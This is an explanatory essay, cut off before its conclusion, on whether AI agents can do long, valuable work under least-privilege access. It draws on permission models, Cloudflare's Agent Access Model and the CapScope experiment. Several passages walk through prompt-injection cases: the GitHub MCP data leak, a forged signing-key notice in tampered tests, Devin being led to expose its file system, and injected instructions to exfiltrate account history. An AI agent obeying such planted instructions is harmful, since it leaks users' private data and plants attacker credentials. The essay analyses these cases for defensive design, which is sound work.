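# Can AI agents do long, valuable work with narrowly limited access?

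## What least privilege means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. Least privilege is a much older rule from computer security that a program or person should have only the access the task requires. Hardly anyone in computer security disputes that agents should follow this rule, but people disagree about whether an agent can follow it and still do long, economically valuable work.

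Even for a routine request, it can be hard to know in advance what access an agent needs. Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a failing build, the automatic process that compiles a program and runs its tests whenever the code changes. Before the agent starts, someone must decide what it may read or change. It has to read the code and the log of the failed run, and it will probably have to change something. But the cause could be an error in the code or in the build service's instruction file, an expired password, or a problem with a library in another team's repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history). Each of these calls for different access, and nobody knows which one is the cause until the agent has looked.

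### The rule of 1975

The usual statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The sixth of their eight design principles for systems that several people share is that every program and every user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused.

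Another of the eight, which they called fail-safe defaults, is the basis for the allow-list: a list of permitted operations, tools or addresses, with everything else refused. The argument for an allow-list is that people are more likely to notice mistakes in it. If an administrator forgets to include something, legitimate work stops and somebody complains. If the administrator forgets something on a list of forbidden things, the gap may go unnoticed for years.

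A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, so reading a file and writing to it are separate permissions. A grant is the set of permissions an agent holds for a task or part of one.

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the idea with an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for flights they are responsible for. The airline keeps the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. These permissions are set by role, so a reservation agent can cancel seats even during calls that have nothing to do with cancelling.

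Most organisations do worse than the airline. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used 1% of the permissions they held. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting service, in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. So organisations are adding agents to systems where broad access was already normal.

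### Why an agent fits the rule less easily than an app

Least privilege suits a program whose function is fixed before someone sets its permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses Android apps as an example. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, the user can review that list when installing the app, and an analyst can read the code to see whether each permission has a purpose. An agent offers nothing comparable to inspect, because it starts with a request in plain language and the model decides on the steps as it works.

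In one example, a user asks an agent in a web browser to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, that the work is done. An issue is a bug report or to-do item with a discussion attached. The right grant is easy to write: the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may not touch anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, and the agent no longer needs permission to write. The safe course is to wipe the agent's memory of the session and work out a new grant, but the agent then loses whatever it had learned. The less safe alternative is to keep that memory and work out the new grant while the model's working material includes text written by strangers.

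That text is dangerous because a model does not reliably distinguish what it reads from what its user told it to do. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Blocking every instruction found in such material would leave the agent unable to do much of its work, since a tool's manual also consists of instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues count it as useful behaviour when an agent summarising one issue finds that it depends on a second and reads that one too. An attacker can use the text of an issue in the same way, by writing that the agent should open some private files.

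This explains the interest in limits that hold whatever the model decides. One place to put them is the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness in coding work connects the model to a command line, files and the network. Because the harness runs each call, it can refuse one before anything happens. Another place is a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach, including programs the agent has written itself. A denial occurs when the enforced limits refuse an operation that the agent attempts.

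In one respect, agents are easier to limit than people. Companies settled for permissions by role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software could work out what access the task needs when somebody assigns it. Christodorescu and colleagues are less hopeful about working out access from a request, because users leave so much out. "Fix the build," for example, contains almost nothing about where the fault is.

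### One token, about forty tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two tools, both read-only, and access to that repository alone. The agent reaches GitHub through a tool server, a program that presents GitHub's functions to the model as tools, and logs in with a token, which works like a password. If the user supplies a token of the older "classic" type with the broad "repo" setting, the agent can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can write, according to Parkinson and colleagues.

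In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs showed how an agent with more access than its task requires can leak private data. They planted an issue in the public repository of a demonstration account and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text and fetched information from the account's private repositories. It then published what it had found, including the owner's salary and plans to move to South America, in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The application asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack depends on users having switched to "Always Allow", which the researchers say many do. Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks, and a single demonstration does not establish how often they succeed,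 but it does show that data can leak even when every tool works as designed.

Parkinson and colleagues point out that a narrower token would have prevented it. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes a "fine-grained" token that its owner can limit to chosen repositories, with about thirty repository permissions that can be set individually. The tool server also has its own allow-list. According to its instructions (GitHub, 2026), an owner can enable single tools or groups of tools, and can switch on a read-only mode that blocks tools that can write, even if they are on the list. Least privilege for the summary of issues is therefore available today and takes a few minutes to set up.

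The next task in the same example is the failing build. The server's default selection leaves out the tools that fetch build logs, so somebody has to add them before the agent can investigate the failure. Fixing the build requires write permission, and the cause of the failure determines which one. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, even the broad "repo" setting does not let a token add or change workflow files, which contain the build service's instructions, unless an identical file already exists on another branch. Any other edit to these files needs a separate "workflow" setting. Fine-grained tokens also have separate permissions for a repository's contents and its workflows.

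Fine-grained tokens also have gaps. For instance, they do not work with GitHub's package registry, so an agent whose build fails while fetching a package from there may need a classic token. The owner may then know exactly what access the agent should have but be unable to grant only that access with the available settings.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent sent to fix a failing test does not also get write access to the pipeline, the system that builds and releases the software. This is a sensible default, because an agent that can rewrite the pipeline can get a passing run by removing the failing test. But if the pipeline itself is broken, the default prevents the agent from repairing it.

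### Sufficient, tight and foreseeable

"The agent works under least privilege" can mean several things. A permission here is one operation on one resource. Let *N* be the set of permissions needed for some workable way of completing a task, and *G* the set granted to the agent. The grant is *sufficient* if *G* contains all of *N*. It is *tight* if *G* contains little beyond *N*, with dangerous extras counting more than harmless ones. It is *foreseeable* if the owner could have written *G* before the work began, from the request and what anyone then knew about the system.

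The build repair shows how a grant can pass one test and fail another.

| Grant for the build repair | Sufficient? | Tight? | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token with the "repo" setting | Not if the repair means editing a workflow file | No | Yes |
| Reading one repository and its build logs | For finding the fault, not for mending it | Yes | Yes |
| The same, plus writing code in that repository | If the fault is in the code | Yes | Yes |
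| Exactly the operations that a finished repair used | Yes | Yes | No |

As the first row shows, a token can open every repository its owner has and still lack the one permission the repair requires. The last row matters most for the wider argument. Once an agent has finished, anyone can read the record of what it did and write a grant that covers exactly that work. The record proves that a small grant would have been enough, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have chosen that grant in advance.

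It is easy to satisfy any two of the tests together. For example, full access is sufficient and foreseeable, and no access is tight and foreseeable. The more debatable claim is that one grant can pass all three tests for work that somebody would pay for.

How tightly an agent's access is limited also depends on how long the agent keeps it, which a plain list of permissions doesn't show. If an agent needs write access for ten minutes but keeps it all afternoon, it has more access than it needs for the rest of that time. *Lingering Authority* (2026) concerns coding agents that keep access after the part of the task that justified it is over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines least privilege as giving an agent the minimum access for its current task and changing that access as the task evolves.

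Length makes all three tests harder to pass, but how much harder depends on the kind of work. A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. Such a task may still be predictable. For example, replacing one outdated function call in four hundred files takes a long time but needs the same few permissions throughout. In an open-ended task, the later steps, and so the access they need, depend on what the agent finds along the way. The failing build is a small example, and debugging an unfamiliar company's systems is a large one.

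Optimists about least privilege hold that most valuable work resembles the task with four hundred files, or can be split into pieces that do. Sceptics hold that much of it resembles the debugging task. Under a middle position, the owner has to predict less. Before the task starts, the owner sets only the envelope, which is the most access the agent may ever hold during the task. The agent starts with little access and requests more within the envelope. This just-in-time access begins when a step needs it and ends afterwards. Some proposals also put a price on it.

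### What counts as one permission

A short list of permissions can still give an agent broad access, because a single permission can cover many actions. Many coding agents work under a rule that amounts to "run any program inside this container" (a container is a common type of sandbox). That rule takes up one line on an allow-list, and an owner can write it without knowing anything about the task, but it permits more distinct actions than anyone could list. OpenHands, a coding agent that Hegelich and colleagues use as an illustration, gives the model a whole sandboxed operating system with a command line and a web browser.

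How tightly the container rule limits an agent depends on what the container holds and what it connects to. If it holds only a disposable copy of one repository, with no passwords and no network access, the agent can wreck that copy and little else. Adding the classic token and opening the network would let the agent do everything the token allows under the same rule.

Small permissions can also combine into large ones. An agent that can edit files in a repository and run the tests can run any code, because tests are programs and the agent can rewrite them. Some systems don't offer small permissions for small tasks. With a classic token, the tool that fetches a build log requires the full "repo" setting, which also allows changes to the code. The owner can hide the writing tools from the agent, but the token still allows those changes.

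In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) propose checking the operation, target and arguments of each tool call when the agent makes it. An owner could then allow changes to a single branch of the code, whereas a coarser system could only allow writing to the whole repository. Finer rules are not always better, however. A browser agent acts by clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is nearly useless because the same click can post a comment on one page and delete a project on another. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that sets its rules on the web requests the clicks produce, where it is clear what the action does.

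When a report says an agent did its work "under an allow-list", the strength of the evidence depends on what the list allowed. The result is strong evidence that an agent can work within narrow limits if the items were single operations on named files, but hardly any evidence if one of them was a command line with network access and live credentials.

### What depends on the answer

If agents can do most valuable work with narrow access, their safety can depend partly on the system around the model and less on the model's judgement. Training makes bad actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a guard which refuses improper access 99% of the time leaves attackers the other 1% to exploit. But nobody can misuse a credential that the owner never issued, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes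 that this protection should hold up as agents grow more capable.

The protection holds only if the agent has no other route to the same resource, such as a password left in a file. It also does not prevent harm inside the grant. An agent with permission to change one repository can still put a security flaw into it. The limits also block some of the work that owners want done. If they block too much, owners will widen the grant, and safety will again depend mostly on how the model behaves and on whoever is watching it.

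## The case that valuable work can be split into narrowly permitted subtasks

The optimistic view predates today's agents. In the late 2010s, most writing on superintelligence assumed a single powerful agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could instead take the form of many services, each doing a limited task for a client. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), he had already described a service as something done "in bounded time with bounded resources".

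Large services use smaller ones. Running a chemical-processing plant, for instance, takes organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. People learn and practise these subjects separately, and Drexler sees little benefit in merging the day-to-day work. Their coordinator needs only a little of each specialist's knowledge. A single system that did everything would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them.

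Drexler argued that even cancer research, which sounds open-ended, can be split into smaller tasks: developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and managing projects. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of these as one task for one system to learn. He wrote that practical tasks in general, including consulting users, choosing which systems to use and monitoring the results, are "readily or naturally bounded in scope and duration".

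Least privilege is linked to Drexler's point about boundaries, that a component cannot pass on information it never received, however capable it is and however it communicates with its neighbours. The services a system calls on also indicate what it is doing. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help making neurotoxins could set off an alarm.

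Drexler, however, was writing about the dangers of superintelligence, not about access to files and repositories. A task with a deadline and a budget can still need access that nobody could have listed at the start. His tidiest example is machine translation, which takes text in and gives text out, and he called it "an open question" how many other tasks could work this way.

Language models have since turned out to be far more general than the specialised systems of 2019, but this matters less to the argument than one might expect. In a later essay comparing single agents with organised "agencies", Drexler wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so one very capable model could fill every role, provided that each task had limits on time and budget. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), he pointed to systems in which some models direct other, specialised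 agents as a sign that AI was moving this way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 441* (2026) that Drexler foresaw, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

### From job descriptions to grants

The argument for splitting work under least privilege runs in four steps.

1. Organisations already divide work into roles, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.
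2. Somebody can list the access each role routinely needs.
3. Agents are cheap to create. A company cannot hire a new clerk for every ledger, but it can start a new agent for every subtask, give it a grant of its own and shut it down afterwards.
4. Together, these agents do what one broadly trusted agent would have done.

Microsoft guidance published in July 2026 recommends roles that match the "smallest meaningful units of work", such as searching a knowledge base without changing it, or drafting a support ticket. For workflows that include both finding and fixing a problem, it recommends separate roles for reading and writing.

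A single agent doing a whole job holds every permission the job needs from start to finish. If the owner splits the job into subtasks, each agent holds only the permissions for its own subtask, and only while it is working. The job still uses the same permissions overall, but each agent can do less, and the owner can keep risky combinations of permissions apart. For example, reading text written by strangers is fairly safe if the reader can't change anything, and changing source code is safer if the agent doing it hasn't read that text. The benefit shrinks if one subtask needs nearly all the job's permissions, because the agent doing it is then almost as powerful as the single agent would have been.

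An agent that delegates work to another agent must not be able to grant more access than it has. In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) apply this rule to chains of delegation by requiring each agent to narrow what the next may reach. But they consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent might need, since agents can trigger so many. They would instead limit resources, for example by letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets, and would reuse a company's existing access rules. This supports a weaker version of the second step, in which the owner can specify which resources an agent may use but not every operation it may perform on them.

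The third step also needs qualification. Starting an agent is easy, but Microsoft wants every agent identity to have a named owner, a stated purpose and a shutdown procedure. It therefore advises against creating a new identity for each task. It reports that most deployments keep one lasting identity per agent and put time limits on the permissions.

Drexler supplies the first step of the argument and much of the fourth, and the security engineers supply the second and third. None of them has claimed that *most* economically valuable work fits the scheme; that stronger claim is an extrapolation from what they do say.

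### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare published the most complete design of this kind in August 2026. The company has a commercial interest in its adoption, because the design needs network security and a platform for running software, and Cloudflare sells both. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock contrasts the design with efforts to make each access decision smarter. The aim is instead to "make the agent's capability smaller", which leaves less to decide.

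The case begins with a *task template*, a policy that somebody writes once for each kind of task. It lists what the task may do, such as reading three named tables and posting to one channel. Every later run uses the same template, so the number of policies grows with the number of kinds of task, not the number of runs.

When a run starts, the system checks each permission in the template against what the person behind the task may do, what the agent service may do, and any rules set by the data's owners. Only permissions that pass every check go into the envelope. A manager's template therefore can't give a junior employee's agent access that the employee lacks.

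The agent's credential lasts no longer than the task. It works only with a cryptographic key that the harness holds and the model never receives, so someone who copied only the credential could not use it.

During the run, the harness checks every tool call and blocks anything the template doesn't list. A separate network control limits which outside addresses the agent can reach. If a bug in the harness lets a bad request through, the network control may still stop it.

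Access can only shrink while the task is running. Silverlock calls this part the Trust Ratchet. The template lists events, such as reading confidential records, and the permissions the agent loses when each one happens. The harness fetches the confidential data but withholds it from the model until every control point has confirmed the tighter limits. If any confirmation fails to arrive, the model never gets the data. Nobody can restore a lost permission during the run, not even a human approver, so work that needs more access has to start again as a new task.

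Finally, the system uses the logs to review the template. It proposes removing a permission if many successful runs never used it, and may propose adding one if failed runs keep being denied it. A person decides, and the change applies only to future runs. Silverlock warns against reading too much into the logs, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency.

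Existing standards cover the short-lived credentials, but Silverlock acknowledges that no standard yet defines the templates or the ratchet. The paper describes an architecture and works through an example, but doesn't report a trial.

### Five permissions, then three

In the example, a finance team's agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two of the company's ledgers and posts a summary for the team. The envelope lasts ten minutes and contains five permissions.

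| Permission | When the run starts | Once the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the processor's report | Yes | No |
| Read the first ledger | Yes | Yes |
| Read the second ledger | Yes | Yes |
| Use the vendor's support service | Yes | No |
| Post a summary to the finance channel | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** |

The report counts as protected data, so its arrival triggers the ratchet. The agent then loses both of its connections to the processor before the model receives any of the report's figures.

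Silverlock then supposes that an attacker has hidden an instruction in a ledger memo, telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the harness blocks the request because the agent lost access to the support service when the report arrived. The network also blocks a direct connection. The agent can't easily leak the history through the finance channel either, because it can post only a status and some totals there, in a fixed format with no free-text field. Leaks remain possible if someone has compromised an approved destination or if the format allows too much.

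On an ordinary night, this grant passes all three tests from the previous section: it is sufficient, it is tight, and the team could write it months ahead. When the figures don't match, however, it leaves the investigation to someone else. The support service is there for "defined exceptions", but the agent loses access to it on receiving the report, before it can compare anything. If the comparison reveals a problem that the processor has to resolve, somebody must authorise a new task. Any protected data passed to that task keeps its restrictions unless someone with the authority to lift them does so. The agent also can't explain the mismatch in the finance channel, which accepts only numbers and a status.

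### Different authority for two agents in one job

Coding is a harder test because the same job involves reading untrusted text and changing important files. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) built and tested CapScope, a harness that gives each agent in a job its own permissions.

In their main example, a developer asks for a fix to the failing tests of a login module. A coordinating agent hands the work to two others: a *runner*, which runs the tests, and a *patcher*, which edits the code. Before any of them reads a file's contents, a separate call to a language model sees only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. From these it predicts what the job will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the envelope:

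- read anything in the project;
- write to the source folder;
- run the tests and a tool that checks the code for type errors.

The runner receives a smaller grant, which lets it read the test folder and run the tests. It cannot write.

Suppose an attacker has tampered with the tests so that they print an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with instructions to paste a new one into a source file. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge logins. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't block this edit, because the file is an ordinary part of the project. An allow-list shared by the whole job wouldn't block it either, because the repair requires writing to source files. Under CapScope, the runner may try to follow the notice, but the harness refuses the edit, and the patcher can still fix the real fault.

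Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted malicious instructions in five kinds of place, including documentation, code comments and test output. They ran every combination three times with Qwen3.5-Flash, for 300 runs in all.

| Limits on the agents | Bug repaired | Planted action carried out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 75 | 47 of 75 | 145 s |
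| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 70 of 75 | 46 of 75 | 140 s |
| One grant for the task, shared by all agents | 68 of 75 | 33 of 75 | 194 s |
| A separate grant for each agent (CapScope) | 68 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 316 s |

The last two rows are the best evidence for dividing authority within a job. Giving each agent its own grant cut successful attacks from 33 to 3, and the agents repaired just as many bugs. Runs took longer, partly because agents repeated requests that the harness had already refused. The mean overstates the typical delay, since the median CapScope run took 208 seconds and five runs hit the 900-second limit.

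All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the harness loads automatically. The coordinator is normally the first agent to read such a file. Its own permissions may be narrow, but it decides which parts of the envelope the other agents get. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence how the coordinator describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions are granted for it. Attackers therefore still have a reason to target the coordinator when a job is split.

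In two of the seven failed repairs, the prediction left out permission to write to the source code, so the patcher could not patch it. In another two, the runner worked out the correct edit but couldn't make it, and nobody passed the work to an agent that could. The other three ended with passing tests but ran out of time.

The experiment is a limited test of the wider argument. All four arrangements used the same team of agents, so the results can't show whether a single agent would have done better. The bugs were also small, such as an off-by-one error in a date calculation, and every one was in the project's source code. Permission to edit source files was therefore always the right permission to grant, whereas the owner of the failing build doesn't know which permission the fix will need. The researchers say that their tasks do not represent large rewrites or long-running work.

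### What the argument needs

For the splitting argument to extend from these examples to valuable work in general, three things have to be true.

**The boundaries between subtasks must be known in advance.** They are known for the ledger job because it is the same every night. CapScope's predictions were also usually good enough, although they were made for small repairs. But boundaries can change later. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read-only access because it only has to find problems. Later the team wants the agent to fix them too, and it grants broad access instead of designing a second role. The original division suited the original job, but keeping it sound takes repeated effort, and granting broad access was an easy way to avoid that effort.

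**Work can be split this way only if little useful context is lost between subtasks.** Drexler's chemical plant works because the chemist and the accountant rarely need each other's knowledge. Context was lost in two CapScope runs, where the runner found the answer but the patcher never received it. The barrier that keeps a secret from leaking also keeps a useful clue from getting through. An owner can let agents pass notes to each other, but a note may carry an attacker's instructions along with the clue.

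Working for several people at once makes this worse. Silverlock imagines an agent that serves both Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. The agent can keep their work separate, but then it can't combine what it learns from each, while using only what both may see leaves it with less information. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution, and limits the Agent Access Model to tasks whose authority is settled before they begin.

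**A template is worth writing only if its task recurs often enough.** Suppose a template takes two hours to write, check and approve. For a nightly job, that is about 20 seconds per run over a year. For a one-time investigation, those two hours could be longer than the investigation itself. Rare tasks also produce few logs, so the review process has little evidence for correcting a template that was wrong at the start. Silverlock suggests beginning with a nightly reconciliation, an agent that sorts through logs or one that proposes code changes, all of which repeat. Estimating how much paid work repeats in this way would require data on jobs.

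With CapScope, no one has to prepare a template, because a model writes a new grant for each job. But the model has to write that grant from the request and a list of file names, before any agent has opened a file to see what is wrong.

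## The case that open-ended work needs access nobody can list in advance

Working out what access it needs is a large part of an agent's job when it has to find a fault. Anyone who could list the right files and systems beforehand would already know most of what is wrong. The CapScope test did not have this difficulty because all its bugs were in the source code.

Sceptics can agree that almost any finished repair could have been done with narrow access, but still argue that the owner could not have known at the start which access to grant.

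### An invented outage

Suppose an online shop's checkout begins failing for some customers, and the owner asks an agent to find out why. In this invented example, the shop's engineers can think of six possible causes. The agent must read three systems to check each cause, and no two causes share a system.

| Possible cause | Systems the agent must read |
|---|---|
| A faulty software release | Code repository, build records, release log |
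| A slow database | Query log, disk statistics, history of changes to the tables |
| An expired security certificate | Certificate store, web server settings, renewal log |
| A failing payment company | Payment log, the company's status page, account settings |
| A network change | Firewall rules, address records, network team's calendar |
| An overzealous fraud filter | Filter rules, log of blocked orders, customer records |

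The agent first reads the code, the build records and the release log, and finds nothing that explains the problem. It then checks the database's query log and finds that checkout requests have become very slow. In the history of changes, it finds that someone deleted an index the night before, so the database now has to read a whole table to find one row.

The agent has read six of the 18 systems. To be sure in advance that it had enough access, someone would have had to give it access to all of them, including the firewall rules and the customer records, which had nothing to do with the fault.

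The owner could risk a smaller grant. If the six causes are equally likely, a grant for the first three covers nine systems and leaves out the ones the agent needs half the time. The amount of unused access also depends on which cause is the real one. An agent that works down the table reads 10.5 systems on average, and all 18 if the cause is the fraud filter.

Even the figure of 18 may be too low, because it assumes that the list of six causes is complete. If nobody on hand knows the system well, there may be a seventh cause that no one has thought of. In that case, only access to everything is sure to be enough.

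### Every possible path, and the one taken

The same reasoning applies to any search. Call each course that the work might take a path, and let *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on be the sets of permissions that the different paths need. A grant *G*, written in advance and sure to be sufficient, must contain the union of them all:

*G* ⊇ *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₘ

The agent follows one path and uses one of these sets. The rest of the union is over-privilege, meaning access beyond what the task needs.

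The amount of access left over depends on how much the paths overlap. In the four-hundred-file task they overlap almost completely, so the union is hardly bigger than any single path. In the outage the paths share nothing, so the union is large even though the job might take ten minutes.

The outage is also a mild case, because the agent could have listed all six suspects at the start. Often each discovery determines where to look next. Computer scientists have studied this in property testing, where algorithms judge a large object by inspecting a small part of it. Suppose someone asks *q* yes-or-no questions and chooses each one based on the earlier answers. There is one possible first question, two possible second questions, four possible third questions, and so on. Someone who had to submit all the questions in advance might need up to 2^*q* − 1 of them, which for ten questions is 1,023.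 The proof in *Testing of Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model* (2022) builds the advance list this way, by collecting every question that could come up under any sequence of answers.

Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, use a puzzle that resembles debugging more closely. Each box in a long numbered row holds the number of another box. The task is to start at the first box, follow the numbers for *k* jumps, and report whether the last box holds an even number. Someone who can open boxes one at a time opens *k* + 1. They turn a version of this puzzle into problems that take roughly *k* reads if the searcher may revise the plan *k* times. With one fewer revision, the number of reads grows in proportion to the length of the row. An engineer follows a similar chain when an error message names a service, the service's settings name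 a machine, and the machine's log names a file.

These results don't show that every open-ended search needs a much longer list of questions when it is planned in advance. Canonne and Gur call their family of problems "arguably contrived", although they prove a weaker result of the same kind for a standard problem about networks. They also point to problems where choosing questions as you go gives no advantage, and to a broad class where an advance list needs at most about the square of the number of questions you would ask by choosing as you go.

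The mathematics also counts places to look rather than permissions, and one permission can cover many places. An owner can write "Read any log in the company" in a single line. That makes the union easy to write down but doesn't shrink it, and the owner still has to decide whether an agent should be able to read that much.

### An agent with no fixed program

Christodorescu and colleagues reach a related conclusion by considering the model itself. They write that with a language model "there is no program" for an analyst to study, because the model "represents all possible programs at once". There is also no developer to write the policy, only a user who may know nothing about security.

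Before an agent has a task, then, its possible paths together include nearly everything it could ever do. The task narrows this down, and Christodorescu and colleagues describe the right policy as "only known once the task is specified". That works for a request to comment on issue 745, which names the one thing the agent has to touch. In the outage, the owner has specified the task completely ("find out why checkout is failing"), but 18 systems could still be involved. Diagnosis is therefore a harder case than the one they describe, because the right policy only becomes clear near the end of the work.

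Christodorescu and colleagues also review real attacks, which provide less extreme examples. Devin, a coding agent, had a tool that made a program on its machine reachable from the internet for testing. An attacker planted instructions that led Devin to publish its entire file system with this tool. The tool could be restricted to a short list of safe ports (numbered entry points to a machine), but the right list may differ from one request to the next. They have the same worry about confining Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to particular folders. They still conclude that least privilege will be a necessary part of any defence against prompt injection, and they suggest that a model could ask users about gaps in their requests. That would help if the user knew the answers, but the shop's owner set the task because they don't know which system is at fault.

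Other security researchers describe the same difficulty but don't treat it as insurmountable. Parkinson and colleagues write that the authority an agent needs "may change as execution reveals new subgoals". Surapani and colleagues observe that agents are valuable because they can change course, and that this tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also appears to consider the question open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the institute asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

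### Things the request names and things the agent must find

The argument applies far more to some tasks than to others. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents doing office and technical work, offers a good way to tell them apart. It ranks tasks by "openness", from those where the request specifies the relevant files, tools, rules and people to those where the agent has to discover them as it works.

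They distinguish how open-ended a task is from how long it takes. In a long coding job, the request may name the relevant files, or the agent may have to find them first. In a short weekly check, the agent may read the same figures every time, or it may have to trace which components a new incident has affected.

In one of their examples, an agent has to keep a business report, the workbook behind it and a set of slides up to date. At first, access to those three files seems to be enough. Then a revision arrives in a different workbook, which feeds the first one, and the request mentions neither that workbook nor the person responsible for its data. The agent has to locate the new workbook and then find out whether it is allowed to read it.

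Sometimes the agent must discover the limit on its own authority. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which a bank's customer asks an agent to unlock a card. The agent has to look up the bank's policy and check the card to learn that a security hold forbids this, and that it should offer to pass the case to the security team.

Least privilege can mostly handle the bank example. The bank could write a rule in advance that lets the agent unlock any card that has no security hold, and software could check for the hold each time. The owner doesn't need to know which cards have one. Conditional rules like this can cover some discoveries whose kind is foreseeable, even when nobody can foresee the particular case. A similar rule for the outage might let the agent read any system that the checkout depends on. But that requires an accurate record of those dependencies, and if the shop had one, the fault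 would already be much easier to find.

The distinction also limits how well software can compute permissions from the text of a task, a possibility raised in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. This should work best when the text names what the agent will need. "Checkout is failing" doesn't mention a database index, for example, though software could still make a good guess based on earlier outages. Experiments can measure how often such guesses are right.

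### Organisations that faced the problem with people

Intelligence agencies had the same problem long before AI agents existed. Under the "need to know" rule, officials had to show that they needed information before another agency would share it. The 9/11 Commission objected that this works only if someone can tell beforehand who will need the information. For instance, the National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify one of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi, in January 2000. It was available to others on request, but nobody asked for it.

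An investigator who doesn't know that a record exists can't ask to see it, which is a more serious problem than having a request refused. The Commission warned that questions "may not come at all" unless experts can easily find the clues that prompt them. An agent that has never seen the history of database changes is in a similar position if nothing indicates that the history exists.

The Commission proposed that agencies make their databases searchable across agencies, but still control access to further details by rule and separate each report's content from the sources and methods behind it. The system would record every query. The proposal widened what people could search for and read without giving anyone new power to alter the records.

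Hospitals have gone further, because refusing access there can injure somebody. Many health systems let staff "break the glass", which means opening a patient's record on their own authority and answering for it later (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*). Rostad and Edsberg examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions and found them "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions" (2006, *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*).

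The logs fit a sceptic's view that even an organisation with well-defined jobs can't predict what its staff will need, but they would look much the same if the hospital had drawn its roles badly, or if staff had found the exception quicker than the proper route. Someone who had studied the logs might have foreseen many of those needs. Yeng and colleagues also point out that wide use of self-authorised access makes misuse hard to spot, and they cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon according to which insiders were responsible for more than half of the health sector's data breaches.

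### The argument from competition

An older argument, from Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, holds that restricted systems will lose out even if people can restrict them well. The essay responds to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which work out answers and leave people to act on them, as a navigation app suggests a route for a driver to follow. Gwern expects "agent AIs", which act for themselves, to beat tool AIs on two counts.

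One argument for broad access is that waiting for approvals limits how quickly an agent can finish a job. If human review takes up half of a trading program's decision time, improving the program can at most double its speed. Similarly, if an agent works for 20 minutes and waits another 20 for approvals, a model that works ten times faster only cuts the job from 40 minutes to 22. Removing the wait would halve the original job's time, but it would cut the faster model's time from 22 minutes to 2, so the owner gains proportionally more from removing it as models improve.

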